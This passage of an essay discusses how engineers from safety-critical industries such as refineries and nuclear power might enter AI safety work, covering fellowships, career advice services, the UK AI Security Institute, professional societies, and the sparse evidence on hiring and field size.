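In the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked their fellow safety engineers whether they could realistically extend their idea of safety to the moral, social and economic harms that AI causes. These harms are important but hard to measure.

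Khlaaf's team included discrimination and radicalisation in the hazard table of its Codex analysis, but had little to offer programmers who might lose their jobs. An engineer can enter "unemployment" in the severity column without having the training to predict it. She could keep the hazard log, make sure someone is responsible for each entry and leave the estimate to an economist, much as engineers already rely on specialists when a hazard depends on medicine or the weather.

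An engineer may reasonably decline to widen her scope to protect a standard of competence that took her profession decades to build. But if she tells an AI company that manipulation of its users is not a safety matter, the company may decide it doesn't need a safety engineer.

### Fellowships, advice and professional societies

Engineers who want to move into AI can try several routes, though few were designed for them. Fellowships are the best documented. They give engineers a few months to produce work that AI researchers can read, and they let possible employers assess the engineers before anyone commits to a job. Mylius finished his fellowship with a paper on STPA and a working tool. The Constellation Institute's Astra Fellowship has a similar purpose and is meant to ease hiring bottlenecks, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

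80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, invites people with skills in technology, security, law, policy, finance or education to talk to its advisers about AI. The invitation doesn't mention safety engineering, but it extends to any field related to how people adopt or govern AI. Process safety engineers would qualify, but they would have to recognise that the description includes them.

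The UK's AI Security Institute hires technical staff for the government. The essay *Reflections on AISI* recommends working there to people early in their careers, who would have leading researchers as mentors, and to experienced research directors. An engineer who has spent 20 years in refineries fits neither group, so although she might still be useful there, she would have to make the case herself.

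Some people avoid the hiring process by founding a company. Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz, two quantitative analysts, left Bank of America to start Exona Labs, which helps insurers price AI risks, according to BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* (2025). This route suits people from finance particularly well because insurers already pay for risk analysis. A start-up would probably have more trouble finding customers for investigations of near misses that AI companies prefer to keep private.

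Professional societies help engineers learn about AI without leaving their industry. The Safety Critical Systems Club runs seminars, working groups and an annual symposium, and publishes free newsletters. It also has a jobs forum for companies seeking system safety specialists, where an AI company that wanted a few experienced candidates could advertise at little cost.

Another approach is to teach AI developers some of what safety professionals know. *Harnessing AI for a safer world*, published by Engineering X, a programme of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, calls for a professional ethos among engineers who work on AI, with continuing training, systems for reporting errors and bad practice, and forums for studying past disasters. Five university lecturers in Ireland, Britain, Spain and Denmark gave interviews for it, and a common difficulty was that students preferred building things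 to learning methods. The sample is small, but students who have never had to study a failure are unlikely to notice if the AI company they join does no hazard analysis.

### What is known about hiring, pay and numbers

Evidence on what AI employers look for is mostly anecdotal. One career changer recalls in *An AI safety career switch postmortem* that an application form asked for "the most impactful area of AI governance" they had worked on. They had no good answer and could see why an employer would prefer someone with direct experience. A refinery engineer would have the same trouble. She could describe stopping a plant from restarting with a faulty relief valve. That experience is directly relevant to deciding whether to release a model, but a recruiter who has never seen such a decision may not recognize the connection.

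Personal contacts can help practitioners find work in AI. A client of 80,000 Hours reports that an adviser introduced them to the chief of staff at SaferAI, the risk management organisation, who told them about a vacancy they had missed. They had the job within weeks. The testimonial appears on the adviser's own website, which is unlikely to feature clients who are still looking, but it suggests that knowing the right person helps. People who have spent their careers in other industries, such as pipeline inspection, probably don't have these contacts.

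Rejections are common even though employers complain of a shortage. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* calls expertise and staffing in key institutions "uncomfortably scarce", especially in government. Yet Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, who studied politics and now manages AI ethics and safety work at Google DeepMind, received 700 job rejections along the way, according to BlueDot Impact. A shortage and frequent rejections can coexist if employers want people with AI experience and few will train people without it.

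The field is small. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people who want to work on AI safety, estimated in October 2026 that two to three thousand people work full time on trying to make AI go well. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them came from aviation, nuclear power, chemicals or any other safety-critical industry. There also seem to be no published figures on how many safety professionals apply for AI jobs, what share succeed, how their pay changes or how long they stay.

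Without such figures, nobody can say whether AI companies are turning safety engineers away or whether few engineers apply. Rejections would be a reason to change how the companies recruit, while a shortage of applicants would be a reason to advertise where engineers look for work, and perhaps to pay them enough to leave a secure job at a power station. A company could learn a good deal in an afternoon by counting the job applicants who have at least five years in a safety-critical industry.
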